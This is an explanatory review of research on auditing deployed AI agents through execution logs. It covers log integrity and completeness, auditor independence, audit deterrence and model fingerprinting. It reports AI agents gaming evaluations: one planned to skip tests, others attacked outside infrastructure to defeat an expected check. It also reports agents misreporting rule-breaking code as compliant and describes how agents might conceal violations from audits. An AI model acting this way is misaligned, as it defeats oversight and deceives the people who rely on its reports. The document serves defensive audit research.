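# Auditing deployed AI agents when only the operator holds the execution logs

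## What an agent's execution log contains and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a language model, connected to tools such as a web browser, file system, payment service or email account, which it uses to act over many steps with limited supervision. If asked about an unpaid invoice, an agent might open it, look up the supplier and pay, whereas a chatbot built on the same model would only answer. According to Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals and the less people intervene or tell it how to achieve them.

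An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it. The operator may have built the model or may use another company's, as Microsoft did when it put OpenAI's models into its own products. The operator's software writes an execution log, which is an ordered record of the run's inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and errors. If a customer later complains, or a regulator wants to know how often the agent oversteps its instructions, this log is usually the fullest evidence, and the operator normally decides who reads it. An outside evaluator, meaning any person or body outside the operator that judges the agent, does not have the log at first.

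### One run, entry by entry

The model inside an agent only produces text. A program around it, which researchers call the scaffold or harness, sends the model its instructions, carries out any tool call in the reply, and adds the result to the next prompt. This loop repeats until a stopping condition is met. It can run for anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The harness normally also writes the log.

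In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm whose agent is allowed to read and summarise the documents in one folder and email documents to people outside the firm. On 4 March 2026 the agent, working for an employee with the account name "alvarez", emails an attachment to an outside address. The entries below for the approval and the sending come from that paper. The other rows show what else a full log of the run would contain, based on the list of log contents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

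| Step | What a full log entry holds |
|---|---|
| The employee sets the task | The operator's standing instructions to the agent, the employee's request, the account name, the versions of agent and model |
| The agent reads the folder | The tool's name, the folder requested, the text that came back or the error |
| The model drafts the email | The complete prompt, including the folder's text; the model's reasoning, if the system exposes it; the draft; the time and the amount of text processed |
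| The employee approves | A reference to permission "g-5531", issued by the firm's authorization server |
| The agent sends the email | The tool "send_email", the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the time 10:02:14 |
| The mail system answers | Acceptance, or an error message |

The transcript is the part of the log that records what the model read and wrote during the run. It sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Investigators value this text because it can reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought described a plan to pass an evaluation by skipping the tests. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, which makes it weaker evidence of why the model acted than of what it wrote.

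Many logs contain much less than the table shows. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible contents into execution context, inputs and results, runtime figures such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. A logging tool can record some of these and skip the rest. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for software monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often sensitive and bulky. The arguments and results of a tool call are also optional. Under those defaults, the entry for the 4 March email could show that a tool named "send_email" ran, when it ran and whether it failed, but it would omit the recipient and the attachment.

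Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe such an action as covered but not recoverable, because the log proves that something happened but not what it was. In their second example, the gap is harder to spot. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text and a person approves the second attempt. If the log records only the final sending, nobody can tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around the check. Some questions need other information even when the log records every argument. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log may show that a message left the company without showing whether its content belonged to a legally protected class.

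### Who sees what, and who controls each record

Five parties touch the run on 4 March, though one organisation may play several of the parts.

| Party | What it sees by default | What it can do to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, if separate from the operator | The prompts that reach its hosted model and the replies; nothing if the operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines | Keeps its own copy of the model traffic, deletes it on schedule, may withhold it |
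| Operator | All inputs and outputs of the agent | Writes the execution log; can alter, delete or withhold it, or never collect it |
| User | The request, the answers, any approval prompts | Holds account settings, permissions and whatever the interface displays |
| Tool provider, such as a website, bank or mail service | Only the requests that reach its own service | Writes a separate record; can alter, delete or withhold that one |
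| Recipient | The email that arrives | Keeps or deletes the email |

The operator sees the most because every input and output passes through its systems. Chan and colleagues, who call this party the deployer, contrast it with the tool provider, which sees only the calls made to its own service. But the tool provider's log is a counterparty record, written by someone the agent acted on or through, and the operator cannot quietly edit it. The user also holds information that the operator may lack. Ezell and colleagues mention the permissions a user gave the agent, browser settings, and the software on the user's own machine. They also note that a log made of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

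The person affected by an agent's action is in the worst position. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an operator can have a complete technical trace while this person has no notice that an agent acted, no identifier for the action and no way to get it corrected. They add that the person may not need the whole trace. The single action, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and somewhere to object may be enough. An auditor needs more, including the policy version and permissions in force at the time.

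Sometimes nobody holds the log. Ezell and colleagues reported that in August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. There are good reasons for these terms, since a log of an agent's work for a person is nearly a record of that person's affairs. But under these terms, investigators who start work three months after an incident may find that the model developer has no copy, and then they must rely on whatever the operator chose to keep.

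Separate records of an action can all belong to the same firm. In Zhao and colleagues' example, three records of the 4 March email agree. The authorization server logged the employee's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway, the machine that all outgoing email passes through, logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching fingerprint of the attachment. This agreement is strong evidence against an error or falsification by the agent's own software. But the firm owns all three systems, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the teams behind the server and the gateway are independent of the team behind the agent. An evaluator who distrusts the whole firm would want evidence from outside it, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

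### Whether entries are true, altered or missing

If the operator hands over its log, the evaluator has to ask whether each entry is true, whether anyone changed entries after the harness wrote them (integrity), and whether entries are missing. Financial auditors have long distinguished the first question from the last. An international auditing standard calls them occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event that should have been recorded was).

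Integrity is the easiest of these to protect by technical means. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access to the file can edit it unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which prevents deletion and reordering. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. At the highest level, a digital signature lets a third party verify the entries without relying on the original system. An operator who holds the entire hash chain could still rewrite it and compute new fingerprints. To rule that out, someone outside must hold a copy of at least one fingerprint.

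None of this makes an entry true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The harness sealed each record with a hash chain, and all 28 chains verified even though the records were false.

A log can be missing entries even when no one has been dishonest. Dai and colleagues also ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, 19 of 28 runs produced logs with gaps, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments. Every line in those logs was accurate,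 and nothing in them suggested that anything was missing. The researchers noticed the gaps only because their test environment separately recorded the traffic between model and harness.

It remains unclear how often execution records mislead readers in commercial deployments. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records, from five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, with a second account and found that 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The conditions that let a misleading record go unnoticed are more widespread. In all sixteen agent frameworks whose source code they examined, the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the same software wrote. A language model examined the code and quoted a line to support each verdict, and a model from another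 vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

A log can be incomplete even if its signatures and hash chain verify. In an example invented by Zhao and colleagues, a firm's agent log passes both checks but lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that bypassed logging, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signed log does not contain enough information to determine which happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a protected logging system, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do.

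### Access to a model and access to its record

Evaluators of AI systems usually describe their position by how far they can see into the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the terms:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, for instance the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
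- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and allows further training. A restricted variant lets evaluators run any analysis they like without being able to copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how the operator uses it: source code, training data, internal test results, deployment details.

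Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which most voluntary external audits relied on at the time, is inadequate. The space of possible inputs is too large to search, so ordinary test sets miss rare failures such as hidden triggers. An evaluator who sees only outputs cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers on them without fixing the fault. The researchers concluded that closer scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access, and that audit reports should state what access the evaluator had.

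*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries less risk than deeper forms of access. The paper also treats the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This assumption is reasonable for a model that answers isolated questions but much less so for agents, because two agents built on the same model can have different tools, permissions and instructions, as Chan and colleagues note, and users can connect more services after a test ends.

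Deeper access to the model does not close that gap. An evaluator with the complete weights of the model in Zhao and colleagues' example could study its tendencies and still not know whether it emailed anyone on 4 March, because the weights are the same before and after the email and the same for every other customer of that model. An agent's configuration can show that the agent was able to email any address, but only a record of the run shows what it did. The execution log fits best under outside-the-box access in Casper and colleagues' scheme, as a deployment detail, and an evaluator could have everything else on their list without it.

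An evaluator who runs an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) is in effect its operator during the test, and often gets a very good log, with the prompts, tool results and any exposed reasoning as well as the scores. The log covers only tasks the evaluator thought of, usually performed on dummy accounts. It can support conclusions about what the agent tends to do under those conditions, but it is not direct evidence of what the agent did for paying customers. Testing the operator's live product is more realistic, but the operator keeps the log.

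In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to make the real use of agents more visible. With an agent identifier, such as a label attached to each request, a website or bank could tell that an agent was acting, and possibly which one and for whom. Real-time monitoring would flag forbidden or unusual behaviour as it happened, without requiring anyone to store the data. Activity logs, held by operators and tool providers, would support investigation afterwards. The logs would be more detailed where the risk was higher, and access would be limited to what the inquiry needed. Chan and colleagues offered these as options to study. They worried that governments or operators could use them for surveillance, and acknowledged that people who run downloaded models on their own hardware could avoid them. Since then, the EU has enacted logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, and standards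 bodies have started drafting guidance on logs and agent authorization. Research on agent logs has also grown, and Wang and colleagues review 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026.

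## Theory: what must exist before an outsider can check a claim about an agent

An operator can keep detailed logs and still leave an outsider unable to check its claims about its agent. Operators claim in product documentation, answers to buyers and incident reports that a person approves every external email, that the system logs every action, or that an evaluation showed the agent is safe. Zhao and colleagues, who invented the example of the firm with the document agent and the email of 4 March, ask what must exist before anyone can test such claims. Much of their answer concerns preparation, because the parties have to agree on what would settle the matter before anyone opens a log.

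### Turning a statement into a claim that records can settle

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable and have named writers
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

This test is adapted from an international standard for assurance work, which requires a practitioner to ask, before accepting an engagement, whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone reads a record. The invented firm's statement, "a person approves every external email", sounds more precise but also fails, because it doesn't specify the policy version, the period, the record that would show approval, or who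 writes that record.

The repaired claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The firm's authorization server issues permissions called grants. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out, and a grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf does not count. A person can approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

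Someone who read the original statement would probably think it covered emails without attachments, and that a person looked at each email separately. The repaired claim is more precise but includes neither, so an operator that passed the audit could not fairly use the result to advertise the original statement.

The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* when the records show that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. When the violation is an absence, such as a grant that nobody issued, the log that should contain the missing item must also be complete for the relevant period.

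### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues take the March claim through five situations, which they label A to E.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, but it lets the agent email any domain when the task involves only one outside lawyer. This excessive permission is worth reporting. The auditor cannot determine whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no record of any email.

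State B adds the three matching records of the 4 March email. The approved grant covers the recipient and attachment recorded in the gateway's log and was valid when the agent sent the email, so this email complied with P-7. The auditor must still match every other delivery that month in the same way before calling the March claim supported.

State C concerns an email that the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that someone using the "alvarez" account pressed a confirmation in the chat interface, and the gateway's log shows the delivery, with a matching attachment. But the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for the email, and this contradicts the March claim. The finding shows only that the firm lacks the kind of approval its policy demands; the employee may well have wanted the email to go out. According to a draft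 standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

In State D, the agent's log entry for another email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other systems. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. As in State C, no surviving record contains a grant, but here the lost log may have contained one, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a failing, separately from the question of whether anyone broke the policy.

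In State E, the signed log lists three external emails while the gateway shows four. The server has no grant for the fourth, but this case differs from the email to the press address because more than one user can send from the account shown at the gateway. If a person sent the fourth email, a claim about what the agent sent does not cover it. The gateway could resolve this if it recorded which program submitted each email.

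So the auditor can decide the March claim only because of the email to the press address. Without that email, no number of compliant emails would have been enough to decide it.

### Why a clean log is not enough

The proofs behind these verdicts need only a small model. The *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. *Independent writers*, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. If an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave that approval.

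A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

Suppose two worlds left identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict in both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the worlds, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". The other impossibility results all come from constructing such pairs.

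**Coverage.** Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. Now suppose it also sent a third email without a grant and did not log it. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can never soundly conclude that every email had a valid grant. The same problem arises whenever a violation could leave no trace in the independent records. The usual remedy is a record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear. Financial auditors do something similar when they start from a third party's confirmation and trace it back into the company's books.

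**Authorization.** Suppose only the agent's log shows that a person approved the recipient and the attachment. The same log could exist in a twin world where nobody approved them and the agent logged an approval anyway. Support therefore requires an independent record of the approval, and that record must cover the arguments that determine what the action does. For P-7, an independent log showing that the employee approved "an email" would not be enough if it didn't name the recipient.

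**A log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete.** Suppose the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and an outside party holds a copy of its latest fingerprint, but the third email never entered the log. Every signature verifies whether or not the agent sent that email, so the auditor is no closer to a supported verdict. Dai and colleagues' falsified records show the same problem in practice, since all of them passed their hash-chain checks.

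The claim is easier to refute than to establish, because one authenticated exception can refute it, while even thousands of compliant emails could not establish it. If the records establish that the agent sent an email within the claim's scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, then the agent violated the claim regardless of what else it did or failed to log.

These results give only necessary conditions. A firm could have an independent gateway and a perfect log of grants, and its agent could still find a route around the gateway.

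### How far the model's assumptions hold

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful in practice. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the harness inserted text that the model had never produced. The impossibility results hold without the assumption, because giving a party more ways to deceive can only increase the number of worlds an outsider can't tell apart. But contradictions become weaker evidence. In State C, the agent's own entry shows that the agent, rather than somebody else using the account, sent the email, and without the assumption that entry could be invented. An operator rarely has a motive to forge evidence against itself, though an intruder or a disgruntled employee might.

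The independence of the second writer matters more to an outside evaluator. An evaluator who distrusts the whole firm must treat all of it as the audited party, including the teams behind the authorization server and the gateway. The coverage result then implies that the firm's records alone can never support the March claim. Those records can still be strong evidence against the claim, because a firm has little reason to hide a grant that would clear it, although it might lose one.

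The verdicts also don't reflect how many violations occurred. One unapproved email in a million contradicts the March claim as thoroughly as a thousand would. Zhao and colleagues set aside materiality and sampling, which financial auditors use to decide which errors matter and how many entries to check. An operator could reasonably say that a failure rate is more informative, but a claim about a rate would need its own decision rule, because the rule for "supported" and "contradicted" covers only claims that every action complied.

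Zhao and colleagues answer the objection that a person should approve every action by arguing that constant prompts may encourage people to click without thinking, while an approved batch with clear limits remains checkable. They also address the objection that the logging duty in the EU's AI Act is sufficient. They reply that the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

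Even a full set of records would leave some questions open, such as what the employee understood when approving a grant, or whether an email complied with a rule like "disclose no identifying information", which depends on what the email means. The method is also untested, since Zhao and colleagues constructed the records by hand and ran no agent. They propose a trial in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

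### The five conditions for judging a single action

The March claim extends an earlier framework by several of the same researchers. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach about one action and work back to a separate condition for each part of that verdict. The verdict identifies the action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is.

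| Condition | The auditor's question | What Zhao and colleagues add |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | A test of coverage against a record the agent does not write |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context, including retries, blocked attempts and approvals? | A distinction between a logged confirmation and a grant tied to the action's arguments |
| Policy checkability | Does the record show whether the action complied? | Claims about many actions, specified before anyone reads the records |
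| Responsibility attribution | Which person or component was responsible? | Nothing yet; they leave chains of delegating agents to later work |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the record? | A separate test of completeness |

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. They considered adding timeliness and ease of interpretation but concluded that the existing conditions cover both. They also considered privacy, but they see it as a limit on how an auditor may collect evidence, not as part of what makes an agent auditable. The number of conditions depends on the verdict they chose for the audit to reach. A bank that needs to know only whether a payment complied with its policy, and not which sub-agent made it, could do with only four conditions.

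Nian and colleagues also prove a simple result about log formats. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it is useful. P-7 depends on the recipient and the attachment, so a logging tool that omits the arguments of tool calls, as OpenTelemetry's conventions permit, would make P-7 undecidable for every email the agent sent.

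The framework handles omissions from the log less well. One of its measures is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. An auditor who has only the record cannot calculate this fraction, because they cannot count the missing actions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure for phases of a run cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. Yet their definition of accountability in effect requires the auditor to reach each verdict "from the record alone". An auditor may be able to do that for a single email that somebody has already complained about, but the later paper's coverage result rules it out for a month of emails unless an independent party wrote part of the record.

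### Grading the independence of the auditor

Zhao and colleagues also don't address the auditor's independence, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) examine in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They observe that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. But an audit of an AI agent may itself rely on an AI agent, and an auditor with no financial tie to the operator can still use the same model and read logs that the operator could have altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

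| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team with the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Components shared with the agent | Same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | A different model version, but shared tools, safety filters or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can rerun; a separate route to the data |
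| Evidence | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records whose fingerprints an outsider has witnessed | Records with attestation, meaning cryptographic evidence of which program produced them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A regulator's appointee who used the operator's own model to review the agent's account of itself would get 3, 0 and 0, so 0 overall. The argument for this rule is that one weak point is enough to produce an undeserved clean report. A captured auditor will approve any report, an auditor that shares the agent's blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered evidence can support any account. If the operator will not disclose which components its agent uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. An outside evaluator who relies on the operator's ordinary logs gets at most 1 overall, whoever appointed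 them.

#### What shared blind spots cost

The case for grading shared components rests on a standard piece of probability. Let pA be the probability that the agent misses a given fault, pB the probability that an AI auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated). Then:

Pr[both miss] = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of faults go undetected. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% go undetected. At a correlation of 1, 10% go undetected, the same as with the agent alone, because the auditor catches no fault that the agent misses.

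A related formula gives the number of independent opinions that n auditors are worth when every pair has the same correlation ρ:

effective number of auditors = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are worth 1.33 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them reaches two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 study, in which nine language models from seven model families judged other models' output and together provided roughly two independent votes. Under the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.44. Judging a model's output differs from auditing an agent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander describe applying the finding to auditors as indicative.

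Taiko Toeda reran Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations and found a weakness in another step. Ghanem and Al-Bander had assumed that some faults are missed by every reviewer with the same components. Given the correlation from the judging study and a 10% miss rate, about 4.6% of faults would then go undetected however many of these reviewers looked for them. Toeda showed that the same figures also fit a model in which faults vary in difficulty and there is no floor on the share missed. The two models give the same results for one or two reviewers, but with nine, 4.64% of faults go undetected in the original model and 0.94% in the alternative. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe 4.6% as the highest floor compatible with the data, and say that only panels of three or more reviewers could show which model is right.

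#### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. Their example is a hypothetical purchasing agent that matches invoices to orders. An internal team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The estimate rests on values they assumed rather than measured: each agent misses 10% of faults, 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents, and the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches.

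Common causes account for 9 percentage points of the 10% miss rate. Including the few faults that both agents miss by coincidence, the probability that both miss is 9.01%. The second agent catches about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and multiplying this by the 60% reporting rate gives 5.9%. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the common share from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting such figures as expected detection rates for a real system. The model also leaves out faults that the human team might find through its own tests.

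The same internal audit finds none of the faults in two other categories: an operator rewriting the log after the fact and covert coordination between the two agents. This result depends on the assumption that provider-controlled logs cannot reveal these faults at all, not on the declared percentages. A clumsy rewrite might still be detected if it conflicted with a bank statement or another counterparty record. Under the assumption, even a regulator-appointed auditor using entirely different components finds none of these faults from provider-controlled logs. That auditor finds and reports 85.9% and 100% of faults in the remaining two categories.

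#### Trouble with the weakest-grade rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations count against relying on the lowest grade alone. In their model, an internal team with different components and attested records has grades of 1, 3 and 3, and a 51.6% chance of finding and reporting a fault in its worst fault category. An outside firm with grades of 2, 2 and 2 has a 45.8% chance in its worst category, yet gets the higher overall grade. Multiplying the three grades predicts worst-case detection slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them overstates the assurance in 92% of the 64 possible combinations. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade because it is easy to read and points to a weak spot, but they want auditors to publish all three.

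Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure, applied the scheme to the company's own records and found a different gap. Certisyn's register covered 3,413 public web addresses, but Hillier had to exclude 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. In most of these cases, it had stopped exactly at its size limit. A fingerprint of half a page can be correctly calculated, signed and witnessed, and still mislead anyone who thinks it covers the whole page. In response, Ghanem and Al-Bander added a rule that every important record must state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excludes. This helps with honest mistakes but would not satisfy Zhao and colleagues' coverage condition, because an operator that hid an email could also write a false statement of scope.

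### When the agent responds to the audit

An agent that expects an audit may change what it does and what records it leaves. The standard economic theory of law enforcement, from Gary Becker's 1968 work, holds that a penalty deters when the expected punishment exceeds the gain, so authorities can inspect rarely if the penalty is large enough. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this theory to an agent whose provider writes its training objective and can therefore choose how heavily to penalize a violation. The agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it chooses the unauthorized action, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, perhaps by rewriting a command history or working through a poorly logged part of the system.

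More frequent audits deter some agents from violating the rules but give those that still violate them more reason to hide it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a provider doubles its audits from 10% to 20% of runs, and the remaining violators hide their tracks better, so an audit's chance of exposing them drops from 80% to 30%. The share of violations caught then falls from 8% to 6%. If audits catch few violations, agents may have become more honest, or the dishonest ones may have become better at hiding, and an auditor who sees only the catch rate could not tell which.

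The share of runs the provider must audit equals the agent's net gain from a violation divided by the expected penalty when a violating run is audited. That expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the audit exposes the violation despite the agent's attempt to hide it. If the net gain is 10 points, the penalty is 1,000 points and half of audits would still expose the violation, auditing 2% of runs is enough to remove the agent's incentive to cheat. If the agent can erase the evidence completely and still come out ahead after the effort of hiding it, no penalty or audit rate will deter it. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce the gain from cheating.

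Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions: evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the provider can set penalties larger than the loss of the task's reward. The second condition matters most when audits are rare, because an agent that could identify the unaudited runs could then break the rules safely in most runs. The size of the penalty matters on tasks the agent cannot solve honestly. If the agent earns nothing by stopping and can do no worse than earn nothing if caught, an unauthorized attempt with no other downside is never worse for it than stopping. Giving some credit for stopping would make getting caught worse than stopping.

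Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that this is a theoretical prediction, and that Gans and Holden did not test their proposed controls in a working company's network. They applied the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained them. In Gans and Holden's reading, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, and the failures were the small penalty and a grading method that was worth investigating because it was fixed in advance.

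Gans and Holden assume that the agent correctly understands its chances of facing an audit. That assumption fits this incident badly, because OpenAI's grader made no check of the kind these agents were trying to defeat. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) presents a rival model of the incident, in which an attack depends on what the agents believe about the check, not on what the grader does. If they were certain that nobody checked how they had obtained their answers, they would have no reason to attack. As the paper acknowledges, this implies an awkward policy of announcing that cheating will go undetected. An operator who accepted this model would at least need to know both how often it audits its agents and what they believe about oversight.

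Gans and Holden raise two other doubts about their assumptions. A penalty written into the training objective may not change how the agent ranks its options, and the agent may give up nothing by concealing if it uses the provider's computing resources to do so.

An agent that cannot tamper with its log can still use its reports and code to conceal what it did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had no way to alter their logs, yet 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant and 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. A reliable log would preserve such code, but someone would still have to read it and recognise the trick. These figures do not test the prediction that more frequent audits increase concealment.

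The model also gives the provider powers that an outside evaluator lacks, such as writing penalties into the agent's training. A regulator can punish the operator, but then the operator is the one with a reason to hide things. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a contest of this kind between a regulator and a firm. Partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog of cases instead of deterrence. If the firm can also use AI to redesign its conduct more cheaply, the regulator must do more before it deters anything. When people must review every case the AI flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as the number of violations detected.

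## Controlled experiments: testing agents from outside and reading their traces

In an experiment, researchers choose or build the agent, so they know what an evaluator should find and can count how often the evaluator finds it. In some experiments, the evaluator has no execution log and can only probe the agent. In others, the researchers have a good log and work out what a reviewer would miss with only part of it, such as the final answer.

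### Identifying the model behind an agent

An operator could advertise an agent built on an expensive model but run a cheaper one. Asking the agent which model it uses proves little, because the operator can instruct it to give the advertised name. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instead identifies the model from the mistakes it makes when it calls tools.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and different model families split it in different places. The tester asks the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character between "ID-" and "892", exactly into one field of a tool call. OpenAI's GPT-4o usually copies the string correctly. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 often add a line break that causes the parser, the program that checks the call's format, to reject the call. The agent then receives an error message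 and tries again. The smaller Llama tends to cut the string short and keep failing, while the larger one more often fixes the formatting and succeeds.

Before the test, Zhao, Wu and Zhang measured how often each candidate model produced each kind of first result, and how often one kind of repair followed another. For a candidate M, the probability of a whole trace is then:

P(first result | M) × P(first repair | first result, M) × P(second repair | first repair, first result, M) × …

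The tester takes the logarithm and divides it by the number of repairs, so that long chains of retries don't dominate. The tester then adds up each candidate's scores over all the probes and names the candidate with the highest total.

The candidates were GPT-4o (the claimed model for every agent) and five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six are old by late-2026 standards. Zhao, Wu and Zhang profiled them with 50 strings, tested them with 50 new ones, and ran 100 trials per model. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

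| Evidence the tester used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| How predictable each candidate finds the text | 52.6% |
| First result of each tool call | 66.8% |
| Repairs, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
| First results and repairs in order | 96.0% |

The repairs matter most for models from the same family, which cut text the same way. Using only the first result, the tester could do no better than chance at telling the two Llamas apart, or the two Qwens. Adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93% and 97%. Accuracy rose with the number of probes, from 65.2% with one to 92.8% with ten. It stayed above 94% when the researchers told the models to deny their identity.

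The 96% result comes from only 50 test strings. Every 50-probe trial used all of them, so the 100 repetitions show that the result is repeatable with those strings but don't show whether new strings would work as well. The method also always names one of its six candidate models, even if the operator runs a different one.

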